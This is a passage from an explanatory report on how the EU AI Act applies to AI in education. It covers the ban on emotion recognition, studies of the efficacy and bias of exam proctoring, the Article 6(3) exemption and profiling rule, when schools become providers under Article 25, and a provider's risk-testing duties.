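Universities may be moving from checking texts to watching students. Constantin (2026) reports in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in its undergraduate courses, including proofs and programming tasks. Chicago's law school has banned laptops and phones in first-year classes, and Princeton has dropped an honour code more than a century old. Constantin points out that European law regulates the monitoring of students rather than cheating.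 A university that gives up on essays and buys exam monitoring software therefore moves from a largely unregulated tool to a high-risk one, whereas paper exams with a human invigilator do not involve a high-risk tool.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) bans monitoring tools that infer emotions in education, whatever safeguards accompany them. The ban applies to both the companies that sell these tools and the schools that use them. The Commission explained the ban in separate guidelines in 2025, and EPALE's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education* introduces those guidelines to readers in adult education.

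The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as the face, the voice or typing rhythm, and the Commission applies the same limit to the ban on its use in schools. It is therefore illegal for tutoring software to infer from a webcam that a pupil is bored, but the ban doesn't cover software that detects frustration in the words a pupil types, because the content of a message isn't biometric data. The Act's preamble also says that physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions.

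The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Medical reasons cover therapeutic use, but the Commission does not accept general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. Safety reasons cover the protection of life and health, not fraud prevention, so a university could hardly rely on them to catch cheating. The Commission notes that a tool within an exception may still be high-risk, under point 3 or under the separate entry for emotion recognition in point 1.

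Proctoring software comes close to the ban on emotion recognition in education because it often uses the same cameras and microphones as emotion recognition systems. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow eye-tracking that follows where a student looks during an online exam, for example to detect the use of forbidden material, because it infers no emotion. Software that treated a tense face or a trembling voice as a sign of cheating would be banned. The guidelines also treat using an emotion recognition system to infer students' attention as prohibited, so providers have to be careful about what their products infer from a student's gaze. Recording that a student looked away from the screen for twelve seconds infers no emotion, but labelling the student anxious does.

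It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that claims to detect an intention to cheat. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions, so such a product might not be banned. It would still be high-risk as exam monitoring and probably as emotion recognition too. Before buying, a university should ask the supplier for a list of every signal the software uses and every label it can attach to a student. A "stress" or "nervousness" score is a reason not to go ahead with the purchase, even if the score is optional.

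### Whether exam monitoring works

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021) describes the best-known independent test of proctoring software. Laura Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands had 30 computer science students take an exam under Proctorio, a widely used program that flags suspicious behaviour for a person to review. They asked six of the students to cheat and five to behave nervously but answer honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, and a person who independently checked the recordings caught one.

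The researchers likened the software to a placebo because most students believed it would deter cheating, and it might do so as long as they believed it. The experiment was small and tested one product as it stood several years ago, and computer science students probably know better than most how to get around such a program. It does show why a university shouldn't take the absence of flags as evidence of an honest exam, but it doesn't show that proctoring software in general misses every cheat.

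The other worry is that students will be wrongly suspected. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Proctorio had repeatedly failed to detect a face during exams, and had worked only with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove otherwise. In the Gothenburg school case, by contrast, the court left the burden of proof on the parent. In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the university had shown that the software did not discriminate against Pocornie, but it faulted how the university had handled the complaint.

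The ruling settled what had happened to one student, but not whether such software treats groups differently. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues had by then tested this at an American university, in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022). They compared the software's ratings of about 357 students, on one exam from each of four courses, with the students' skin tone, race and sex. The software was significantly more likely to mark Black students and students with darker skin for review. Men and women did not differ overall, but women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be marked than any other group. The researchers could make the comparison because, as teachers, they had the software's ratings for everyone in the course, whereas a student who complains alone has only their own.

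## The exemption for minor tasks and the profiling rule

Some software within the four education entries performs only minor tasks. An admissions office might use AI only to put incoming files into folders, and it would make little sense to regulate that program as strictly as one that ranks applicants. Article 6(3) therefore takes certain listed systems out of the high-risk class. Neither the provider nor the deployer, such as a school, has the high-risk duties for an exempt tool.

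The provider decides whether the exemption applies, in four steps:

1. Check that the tool falls within one of the entries in Annex III. If it doesn't, it needs no exemption.
2. Check that its task meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).
3. Check that it does not profile people. A listed tool that does is high-risk, however minor its task.
4. Check that it is not part of a larger system that influences decisions about individuals.

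If the tool qualifies for the exemption, the provider writes down its reasoning and registers the tool in the EU database. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission can also change the conditions by delegated act. Under the text that Eduverse reproduces, it may add or modify a condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

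*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to companies. Providers therefore depend heavily on the Commission's examples. Its draft guidelines give ten examples of exempt education tools, but several are hard to reconcile with the rules they illustrate.

### The four conditions

Condition (a) covers a **narrow procedural task**. The European Commission gives the example of a system that sorts applications to a school or university by the grade or level applied for. The system files each application under, say, primary or secondary, without judging whether the applicant is suitable. Detecting duplicates, changing the format of data and flagging incomplete forms for return to the applicant can also be procedural. A tool that scores or ranks applications, or labels some documents "less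 useful", does not meet the condition because these tasks involve a value judgement.

The Commission also places a grade calculator and an identity check under (a). The calculator computes a weighted average of a student's test marks, which the teacher consults when deciding the final grade. If someone typed in the weights, the program is probably not an AI system, so its provider would need no exemption and have nothing to register. The identity check compares a candidate's face or identity document with the exam registration. The Commission reasons that it is exempt because a human proctor decides what to do about a mismatch.

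Condition (b) covers tools that **improve the result of a previously completed human activity**. In the main education example, a teacher writes an exam and an AI system checks it for grammatical mistakes, ambiguous wording and inconsistencies with the marking rubric. The system doesn't change the exam's core content or difficulty, and the teacher decides which suggestions to accept. One could argue that this tool falls outside entry (b) of point 3 altogether, because it evaluates an exam paper rather than a student. However, the Commission treats it as listed but exempt, so the provider still has to document and register it.

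This condition requires that a person has already finished the activity and produced a result, which the tool may refine but not replace. The improvement also must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. Read literally, this would exclude a program that notices a teacher has added up a student's marks wrongly, if the correction turns a fail into a pass. Yet the Commission accepts tools that flag errors in finished work. The two statements are consistent if the tool only points out the mistake and the teacher corrects it.

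A second example under (b) is more doubtful. A vocational college uses AI to analyse tutors' recommendations that apprentices take advanced courses, drawing on the apprentices' performance records. The system suggests improvements to the tutors' method, such as considering additional factors, but it may also suggest "alternative courses of action". If that means a different course for a particular apprentice, the system is making its own recommendation and probably profiling the apprentice too. A provider should limit such a system to advice about the method.

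Condition (c) covers tools that detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them. In the Commission's example, a system analyses how instructors grade over time. If an instructor has consistently given high grades for an assignment and suddenly gives low ones to a group of students who did it the same way, the system flags the change. A human assessor then investigates and may adjust the grades. A university may also use AI to review its admissions committee's past decisions as a quality check.

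This condition gives software a larger role than the other three do, because the software's comparison may lead a human to reverse a decision. That role has three limits. The original human assessment must be complete. The tool may compare the decision with earlier ones, but it may not work out criteria from them and propose a new grade. A person must properly review the tool's findings, taking into account what the first assessor considered, so the tool has to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

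Condition (d) covers a preparatory task for an assessment. One education example is a system that indexes, searches and translates admissions files and puts their data into a usable format, so that staff can assess applicants more easily. Another is a system that draws on a student's earlier education and work to suggest questions and topics a teacher can use to find out whether the student is ready for a certain level.

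A task can meet both conditions (a) and (d). A preparatory task (d) must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task (a) can also take place during it. The Commission adds that a preparatory tool may supply general information but not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A program that shows an admissions officer the university's rules on foreign diplomas would therefore be preparatory, but one that concludes that a particular applicant's diploma is not equivalent would not.

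### The profiling rule

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements, all of which must be present:

- the processing is automated;
- it uses personal data;
- its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of an individual.

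AI always involves automated processing, and most education tools use personal data, so whether a tool is profiling people usually depends on whether it evaluates them. Evaluating someone means assessing, judging or predicting something about them, such as their performance, health, interests, reliability or behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, since it depends on the purpose. For example, a program that uses age to predict who will drop out is evaluating people, but one that picks out applicants under 18 so that the university can send their parents a form is not.

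Even a small amount of profiling removes the exemption. If a provider adds a column to its file organiser showing how likely each applicant is to accept an offer, the whole organiser loses the exemption, even if its other functions only sort files. The column predicts a person's behaviour from personal data, which is profiling even though it has nothing to do with merit. An automatic summary of motivation letters would have the same effect if it described applicants as "ambitious" or "a weak communicator".

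The Commission expects education tools, such as those that assign school places and apprenticeships, to profile people often because they tend to analyse or predict a person's academic or vocational path. Most of the ten examples of exempt tools don't profile anyone because they work on files, exam papers or past decisions and don't judge a student. A supplier whose product does judge students should assume the exemption doesn't apply.

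### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Having a teacher make the final decision does not take a tool out of Annex III, and according to the European Commission it does not qualify the tool for an exemption either.

The human's role can still help to show what kind of task the tool performs. Suppose a program marks an essay and the teacher confirms the mark with a click. The program is not improving finished work, because no human had assessed the essay beforehand. Nor is it preparing an assessment, because the proposed mark is itself an evaluation of that student. Now suppose the teacher marks the essay and writes comments first, and the program then points out that the comments on the conclusion contradict each other. The program has a good case under condition (b), because the teacher has already done the assessing.

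Running after the teacher's assessment would not exempt the second program if it also proposed a different mark. It would then be reviewing the assessment instead of improving it, and the Commission excludes tools that produce a materially different result.

The Commission doesn't always follow its own principle. It exempts the identity check largely because a proctor decides what happens next, but proctors also make the final decision with many high-risk exam tools. A better argument for the exemption is that matching a face to a registration settles a simple factual question without assessing the candidate's conduct or ability. According to CADE, CDT Europe objected that several of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk category.

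### Modules that work together

The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This makes it harder for a provider to avoid the high-risk class by dividing a product into small parts. For example, an admissions suite might have one module that extracts grades and work experience from the files, another that compares them with the entry requirements, and a third that drafts a recommendation. The extraction module might be exempt if the company sold it separately, but the suite is high-risk as a whole, so the module cannot rely on its own exemption.

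The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft that the same applies to agentic systems. These systems carry out linked actions, often by coordinating several programs. If a university asked an AI agent to open applications, look up the entry requirements and report which applicants meet them, the agent would not be exempt just because opening a file is a procedural task.

A module linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence the individual case. This test is demanding for a file organiser because its purpose is to structure information. The organiser can still be preparatory if staff read the organised files themselves, but if the files go to a ranking program, the organiser's provider would struggle to argue that the two are separate. The draft does not cover the case where a university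 buys the organiser and the ranking program from different companies and connects them. The organiser's provider can reduce its risk by not advertising the connection, because classification depends on the provider's stated purpose.

### What the written assessment must contain

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it markets the system or puts it into service. According to the European Commission, the document should cover the system's intended purpose, why it falls within Annex III, which conditions apply and why, and why the system does not perform profiling.

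Suppose a company sells universities an admissions file organiser called AdmitSort. Its assessment could read as follows:

1. *Intended purpose.* AdmitSort helps admissions staff organise applications before they assess them. It files each application under the programme and level that the applicant chose. It copies previous qualifications and grades into a table, and flags duplicate applications and missing documents. It does not score, rank, filter or hide applications, and it does not convert foreign grades. Our contracts, user manual and advertising state the same limits.
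2. *Why the system is listed.* Universities use AdmitSort to process applications for admission, so it falls within Annex III, point 3(a).
3. *Why the exemption applies.* AdmitSort only files, copies and compares documents, which is a narrow procedural task under Article 6(3)(a). It completes this work before staff begin to assess applicants, so the task is also preparatory under Article 6(3)(d).
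4. *Why the system does not profile.* AdmitSort processes personal data automatically, but it does not evaluate applicants. It copies grades that schools awarded and choices that applicants made. It does not infer ability or motivation, or predict whether someone will enrol or graduate.

The company excluded grade conversion because turning a French 14 out of 20 into an Irish or German grade can require judging how good the result is, and that judgement may determine whether the applicant gets in. It mentioned its advertising because a sales video promising to "find your best applicants" would contradict the assessment.

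The company also has to update its assessment when the product changes. If AdmitSort gains a feature that summarises motivation letters, the company has to check what the summaries contain before it can keep relying on the fourth paragraph.

Market surveillance authorities can ask for the provider's documented assessment at any time, and they can reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Article 6(4) doesn't give schools the same right to see the assessment, but a school can make receiving a copy a condition of the contract. The Commission also encourages schools to check in the EU database whether a supplier has used the exemption.

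### The proctor's suspicion

One of the ten examples would be hard to defend in an assessment of this kind. During an online test, a proctor notices a student repeatedly looking away from the screen, or typing as if copying from a hidden source, and asks an AI system trained on known cheating behaviour to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's data and reports, for instance, that unusual keystrokes or excessive mouse movements are consistent with cheating. After reading the report, the proctor may begin a formal investigation. The European Commission exempts the system under condition (b), as an improvement to completed human work.

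A suspicion is hardly a completed activity, because it is the reason for starting an inquiry. A system that can deny the suspicion can reverse the proctor's view, which goes further than refining it. The larger problem is that the system seems to meet all three elements of profiling, because it automatically processes a student's personal data to judge the student's behaviour. The Commission doesn't explain why this is not profiling.

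The Commission lists a system that looks for patterns of cheating during online exams as high-risk. The exempt system does much the same analysis, but only after a human has become suspicious. Presumably, a company could not escape the high-risk class just by requiring the proctor to click a button to register suspicion before the analysis starts.

The exemption has some merit, because the system examines only students whom a person has already singled out. It therefore affects far fewer people than software that watches everyone, and it may clear an innocent student. But the proctor is likely to believe a report that agrees with what they already thought, and a wrong report could cause the student to fail the exam. The profiling rule also applies regardless of how many people a system affects. Until the Commission removes or explains this example, a provider would be unwise to rely on it,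 and a university should be wary of a supplier that does.

### Checking teachers and checking recruiters

The check on grading patterns is exempt, but a similar recruitment tool is not. It looks for deviations from a company's earlier recruitment decisions while evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The European Commission accepts that this tool could meet condition (c), but refuses the exemption because it says the tool profiles the recruiters.

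The two results are compatible if the grading tool examines decisions and the recruitment tool examines people. The Commission hints at this distinction in an example about public benefits, where a check on past decisions is exempt as long as it doesn't evaluate staff performance. In practice the distinction is hard to draw. A program has to keep a record of how an instructor usually grades to detect that the instructor has suddenly become stricter, and performance at work is one of the personal aspects that profiling covers.

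A school can reduce its legal risk by having the tool compare groups of grades without teachers' names and by never using its results in staff appraisals. A tool that a provider intends for monitoring and evaluating teachers' performance would in any case fall under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment.

The students' position is also unclear. In the Commission's example, the low grades stand out because the students completed the assignment "in the same manner" as earlier students. A program can establish that only by comparing the students' work, which comes close to marking it a second time. A tool that compares only grade distributions, and finds for example that one class's average fell from 14 to 9 in a year, avoids this problem. It gives the reviewer less information, but it is much easier to defend as exempt.

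### Whether meeting one condition is enough

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies where the system meets any of the four conditions. The European Commission concludes that meeting one condition is enough, and that the provider does not have to assess separately whether the system poses a significant risk. According to CADE, CDT Europe wants the guidelines to state that a system that materially influences decisions stays high-risk even if it appears to meet a condition.

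The wording favours the Commission, since under the law the exemption "shall apply" where any condition is fulfilled. A second, open-ended test of harm would also leave small suppliers unsure whether even simple sorting software was exempt. But the Commission also says that providers must interpret the conditions in light of the requirement not to materially influence the outcome. If it applied that principle consistently, there would be little disagreement, because a tool that shapes the decision would not meet any condition. The disagreement matters because examples such as the proctor's tool don't follow the principle.

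Assessment bodies stand to gain from the exemption as written. The e-Assessment Association lists finding marking anomalies and helping with moderation among the uses it thinks deserve lighter treatment. Conditions (b) and (c) already cover much of this work, as long as the software doesn't evaluate candidates or examiners.

A cautious provider would add a fifth paragraph to the written assessment, explaining why the system does not materially influence decisions. AdmitSort's provider, for example, would have to consider what happens if the program misreads a grade of 15 as 13 and the university rejects everyone below 14. Copying grades is a purely procedural task, but the mistake would decide the outcome. The provider could address this by displaying the original transcript next to every copied grade and instructing staff to check it before they reject anyone.

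## When a school becomes the provider of a tool

A school that buys an admissions or marking program is normally only its deployer, and the company that sells the program handles the classification and resulting paperwork. But a school can take on the provider's full duties, including risk management and registration in the EU database, if it builds a high-risk program itself, puts its own name on one, or uses a tool for a purpose the company never intended.

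This can happen in four ways:

- The school builds a high-risk system, or has one built, and uses it under its own name.
- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

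A school that builds a system is a provider under the ordinary definition, even if it never sells the system. This is because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 25(1), reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, sets out three other situations in which a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes a provider.

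Most schools will rarely become providers. *High-risk AI*, Utrecht University's guide for its staff, says the university will probably be a deployer in most educational cases. It adds that a system the university builds only for its own use must meet the same requirements as one on sale.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

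In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, information systems professor Daniel Schnurr applies this definition to a recruitment program. His examples also apply to schools, such as one that buys a high-risk program to mark French essays.

If the school retrains the program on its own pupils' old scripts, the marks may become less accurate for some groups. The retraining is probably a substantial modification unless the supplier's assessment covered it. If the school instead uses the program to choose pupils for a bilingual stream, its purpose changes from evaluating learning to deciding admission. Schnurr thinks a change from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial.

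Smaller changes are harder to classify. The school might give grammar more weight through a settings screen that the supplier provides. Schnurr treats a similar case as unresolved, because the risks can shift even if the code and training data haven't changed. The supplier ought to have assessed any setting it offers, and if it has, the school remains a deployer. It is also unclear whether using the same program to mark history essays would make the school a provider, because this expands the program's purpose but stays within the same listed use. If the supplier replaces the underlying AI model, a school that merely accepts the update does not become the provider, because any modification is the supplier's.

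Much therefore depends on how broad the supplier's conformity assessment is. Schnurr points out that this is a strategic choice for suppliers, since it determines who has to reassess the system later. A narrow assessment is less work for the supplier but leaves its customers less freedom to change the system. Before buying, a school should ask for a written list of the changes the assessment covers.

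A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require anyone to repeat tests on parts that the change leaves alone, as Schnurr notes. Schnurr would keep routine updates outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes add up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, though the views are Schnurr's own. (A separate test, on significant design changes, matters for tools sold before the duties begin.)

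### A teacher who marks with a general chatbot

Suppose a history teacher pastes 28 essays into a general chatbot, asks for a mark out of 20 for each and enters the marks in the grade book. The marks count towards the term grade, so the chatbot is doing what entry (b) of point 3 describes. Because the teacher is using it at work, there is a deployer, normally the school. Who the provider is depends on what the chatbot company has told its customers.

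If a company promotes its chatbot for marking, for instance with an advertisement showing a teacher using it to grade essays, the chatbot is a high-risk system as sold. The company is its provider and the school is an ordinary deployer.

Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, the result is the same if the company presents the chatbot as useful for nearly everything, or if it excludes marking only in its terms of service while its examples encourage it. However, Article 25(1)(c) applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and such a company will probably not have classified its chatbot that way. Read literally, the clause could make the school the provider because of the company's mistake. It makes more sense to ask how the company should have classified the chatbot, since otherwise a company could pass its duties to its customers by getting the classification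 wrong.

If a company clearly and consistently rules out marking in its terms, help pages, sales material and technical documents, its chatbot is not high-risk as sold. It is then difficult to decide whether a teacher who uses it for marking has changed its intended purpose.

One argument is that a teacher who uses a chatbot outside its intended purpose has misused it but has not become responsible for its design. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, and typing a prompt doesn't alter the provider's documents. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose.

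The opposing argument is that Article 25(1) expressly mentions both deployers and general-purpose systems, so the clause would have almost no effect if only the original provider could change the purpose. Schnurr says the deciding factor is putting a system to a high-risk use, even without any technical change. But Schnurr finds the rule much less clear where employees drift into such a use with a general assistant, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers.

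A sensible reading would distinguish a one-off use from an adopted practice. A teacher who marks one set of essays with a chatbot has probably misused it, but a school that tells all its staff to mark with it, or circulates a standard marking prompt, has given the chatbot a new purpose. The wording doesn't make this distinction, so a school can't rely on it.

Companies face the same uncertainty. According to Computing at School's *Navigating the EU AI Act*, the terms of service for tools such as ChatGPT and Claude usually prohibit using them for marking. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, asks what a provider has to do, beyond pointing to its terms, to show that a customer's use was unauthorised.

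Other uses of a chatbot around exams carry less risk. Schnurr describes a university whose staff use one to draft exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade the answers by hand. Schnurr finds it hard to say whether this is close enough to a listed use. Drafting an exercise doesn't evaluate anyone, so it should fall outside entry (b). A sample solution comes closer because the examiner compares students' answers with it, but a person still evaluates them. Staff should check the solution themselves before using it, since an error could lower every student's marks.

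### When the teacher acts alone

The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Utrecht's example is teachers who try out a tool purely for private experience. Marking pupils' work is professional use, even at home on a private account, so either the school or the teacher is the deployer.

The Act doesn't settle whether the school or the teacher is the deployer when a teacher uses a chatbot for marking. It may be the school, because marking is part of the teacher's job and the school issues the grades. But an individual can also be a deployer, and it would be odd to say a school used a chatbot "under its authority" if it had forbidden this and knew nothing about it.

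In most cases the better answer is that the school is responsible, not the individual teacher. The school decides how its teachers mark, and it can organise oversight, keep records and inform families, which a single teacher can hardly do. The strongest case for an exception is a teacher who secretly uses a tool despite a clear ban. Even then, a school that discovers this and lets the marks stand has adopted them.

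A school policy cannot make marking any less high-risk. Calling the chatbot's marks "advisory" doesn't help, because the Commission treats a tool that only proposes grades as high-risk. But a policy can change the evidence about who decided what. If it allows teachers to mark with a general chatbot, the school is clearly the deployer and has a weak defence against being the provider too. If it forbids this, the school can argue that a teacher who did so acted outside its authority, though the argument is weaker if everyone ignores the ban. Computing at School warns that informal grading with generative AI exposes a school to significant risk even if it has no formal policy.

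A useful policy would name permitted uses, such as drafting exercises or commenting on work that doesn't count toward a grade, offer an approved tool for anything else, and tell staff whom to ask. Utrecht asks staff to report any tool they think may be high-risk, and notes that a few adjustments are sometimes enough to put it in a lower risk class.

### A university that builds its own grader

Suppose a university connects a commercial language model to its exam platform. Its program sends each answer and the marking scheme to the model, then shows the examiner the proposed mark and a short justification under the university's name.

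The university is the provider because it developed the system and put it into service for its own use. It is also the deployer because its examiners use the system, so it has both sets of duties. The company supplies a component and has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but it is not the provider of the grader.

The company's terms and sales material do not change these roles. The university is the provider because it built the grader, even if the company's sales team proposed the project. The terms affect whether the university may use the model for grading and how much help it can expect. If a contractor builds the program for the university, the university is still the provider as long as the program runs under its name.

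Training the model further on old exam scripts could in principle also make the university the provider of a modified general-purpose model. This is unlikely, because the Commission set a high threshold for such changes and expects few organisations to cross it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that an organisation above the threshold has model duties only for its own modification. The grader has to meet all the high-risk requirements either way.

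The Act exempts systems that universities develop and put into service solely for research. This exemption can cover a doctoral project that compares AI marks with human marks on old scripts, but not a pilot whose marks count for this year's students. A second exemption, for testing before a system goes into service, doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Utrecht advises researchers to report a potentially high-risk tool in good time if they eventually want to use it in teaching.

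### A ministry that offers a branded platform

If an education ministry buys a licence for an existing high-risk grading platform, puts its own name and logo on it and offers it to every secondary school in the country, the ministry becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(a). The schools whose teachers use the platform are deployers, and they have no provider duties as long as they follow the ministry's instructions.

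This is the only one of the three situations in Article 25(1) where the law expressly allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. The ministry and the company could therefore agree that the company keeps the provider's duties, which is sensible because the company knows how the software works. The Act doesn't explain how far such a contract binds a market surveillance authority, so the ministry should not treat it as complete protection.

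Whether the platform was already high-risk depends on the company's sales material. If the company sold it only for practice exercises, the ministry would not become a provider under point (a) by adding its logo, because that point covers only high-risk systems. But if the ministry then sent schools a circular recommending the platform for end-of-year grades, it would have changed the intended purpose, and point (c) would apply. Once the ministry is the provider, its circulars and training videos help define the platform's intended purpose, so it has to check them as carefully as a company checks its advertising.

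The rule could also affect a single school. Many products let a school upload its crest to the login page. Point (a) probably covers only those who present a system as their own, but on a literal reading, the crest could count as putting the school's name on the system. A sentence in the licence that leaves the provider's duties with the company would largely remove the doubt.

### A school that uses a feedback tool for final grades

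The pronunciation tool in the Commission's examples, listed by the AI Act Service Desk, is not high-risk because its feedback is not used in grading. But a school might decide to make the tool's score count for 20% of the final grade in English.

The school has deliberately put the tool to a listed use, which is the clearest example of a changed purpose under Article 25(1)(c). If the company consistently limited its tool to practice, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. It would have to show, among other things, that the scores are accurate enough to grade pupils with different accents, which the company may never have tested.

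If the company's brochure promises "less time spent on grading", the tool was high-risk when the school bought it, so the company is the provider and the school is only a deployer. A school that wants to rely on the brochure should keep a copy, because companies change their websites.

A teacher who glances at the tool's progress chart before settling a final grade is a borderline case. The Commission treats an assistant as high-risk when its end-of-unit reports inform teachers' grades, so a school that doesn't want to become the provider should tell teachers to leave the tool's scores out of grading altogether.

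### What the original provider still owes

When a school becomes the provider of a system under Article 25(1), the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but Article 25(2) still requires it to cooperate closely with the school. Under the 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for example for testing. The company may still protect its trade secrets.

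The company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This opt-out makes sense only when someone changes a system's purpose, because a rebranded or modified high-risk system was already high-risk. The school with the pronunciation tool would therefore get little help when it most needs it, whereas the ministry could demand documents that the company should already have.

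Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, such as the company behind the university's language model, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A university that downloads an open general-purpose model is therefore supposed to have an agreement with the model's developer, which may be hard to obtain. Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2). It is unclear whether a company that has forbidden high-risk uses must still help a customer who builds a grader on its model.

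The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, added breaches of both paragraphs to the Act's list of finable infringements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and those slightly larger, it is whichever is lower. The new entry covers "providers and operators", so it can apply to both parties to the written agreement. In principle, if a university built a grader without such an agreement, both the university and the model company could be fined, though each country decides how far to fine public bodies.

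These rights are of little use if the original supplier doesn't know that anything has changed. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the new provider to notify the supplier, and a supplier with many customers can hardly monitor them all. A school that plans a change should write to the supplier first, if only to learn whether it is willing to help.

### The missing guidelines

Many of these uncertainties are left to Commission guidelines on Article 25. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists separate guidelines on substantial modification. The draft guidelines of May 2026 only repeat the three situations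 in Article 25(1), with more detail promised in a later document.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, but sets no date for them. There was no sign of them by early December 2026. The draft does not settle how much use by a deployer's staff amounts to a change of purpose, which is the question schools most need answered.

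### Whether schools can carry a provider's duties

Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association told Times Higher Education that universities might have to "change everything" about how they use AI (*Looming EU AI act could force universities to ‘change everything’*, 2026). Jørgensen saw a risk that teachers who assess students with ChatGPT would be acting illegally, and said that universities with their own formal tools faced compliance problems too. Jørgensen also argued that the large language models do not meet the Act's criteria on transparency and training data. These comments date from April 2026, before the draft guidelines came out, but the guidelines do not remove the difficulty. A secondary school has no engineers to test a marking system, and even a university with a computer science department cannot document a model whose maker won't share the details.

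Schools can usually avoid becoming providers by buying a tool whose provider has assessed it for marking, or by having people do the marking. In practice the rule works more as a ban on improvised high-risk tools than as a burden. The ban is reasonable because a wrong mark does the same harm whoever set up the software. In Gothenburg, the city's own school authority ignored warnings about the distance setting.

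The Act also requires providers' quality management to be proportionate to the size of their organisation, though the required level of protection stays the same. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation. Public schools probably can't, because the EU definition of such companies generally excludes bodies under public control. That is hard to justify, since a school with 40 staff has less technical expertise than most software start-ups.

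The objection is strongest for universities that have carefully built their own grader. If the duties lead them to abandon it, they may end up with a commercial product they understand less well. Universities could avoid this by sharing the work. Under Utrecht's reading, a university that makes a tool available to others is its provider, and one that uses a ready-made tool is only a deployer. One university, or a national body acting for several, could therefore assess a grader once, and the others could use it without repeating the assessment.

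## The provider's checks and its entry in the EU database

Before a high-risk tool reaches its first user, the provider must design and test it to meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, set up a quality management system, assess the result, sign a declaration, add a CE marking and register the system in the EU database. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces sets out each step.

Suppose a company in Toronto sells European universities a program called QuietHall, which watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags possible cheating for an invigilator to review. QuietHall falls under entry (d) of point 3 and profiles students, so it can't be exempt.

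### Risks, data and testing

Article 9 requires the company first to identify the risks that QuietHall could pose to students' health, safety or fundamental rights when universities use it as intended. It must then estimate those risks, along with any that would arise from foreseeable misuse. A student with a tic disorder might be flagged repeatedly for looking away from the screen. A busy university might fail students because of a flag, without anyone watching the recording. The company should remove such risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and inform universities about the rest. After the launch it repeats the process using what it has learned from customers.

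The duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The company can't control a student's internet connection, but it can control how the program reacts when the connection drops. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", which Article 9 does not define. No outside auditor takes part in the assessment, so in practice the company decides what is acceptable.

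The company must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, and take into account how much technical knowledge and training its customers probably have. A company selling a reading test to primary schools can't assume that anyone there knows how to interpret a confidence score.

The company also has to test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. For example, it might decide that QuietHall may wrongly flag at most 2% of honest students overall and 3% in any one group. If it chose the limits after seeing the results, it could pick ones that the program already met.

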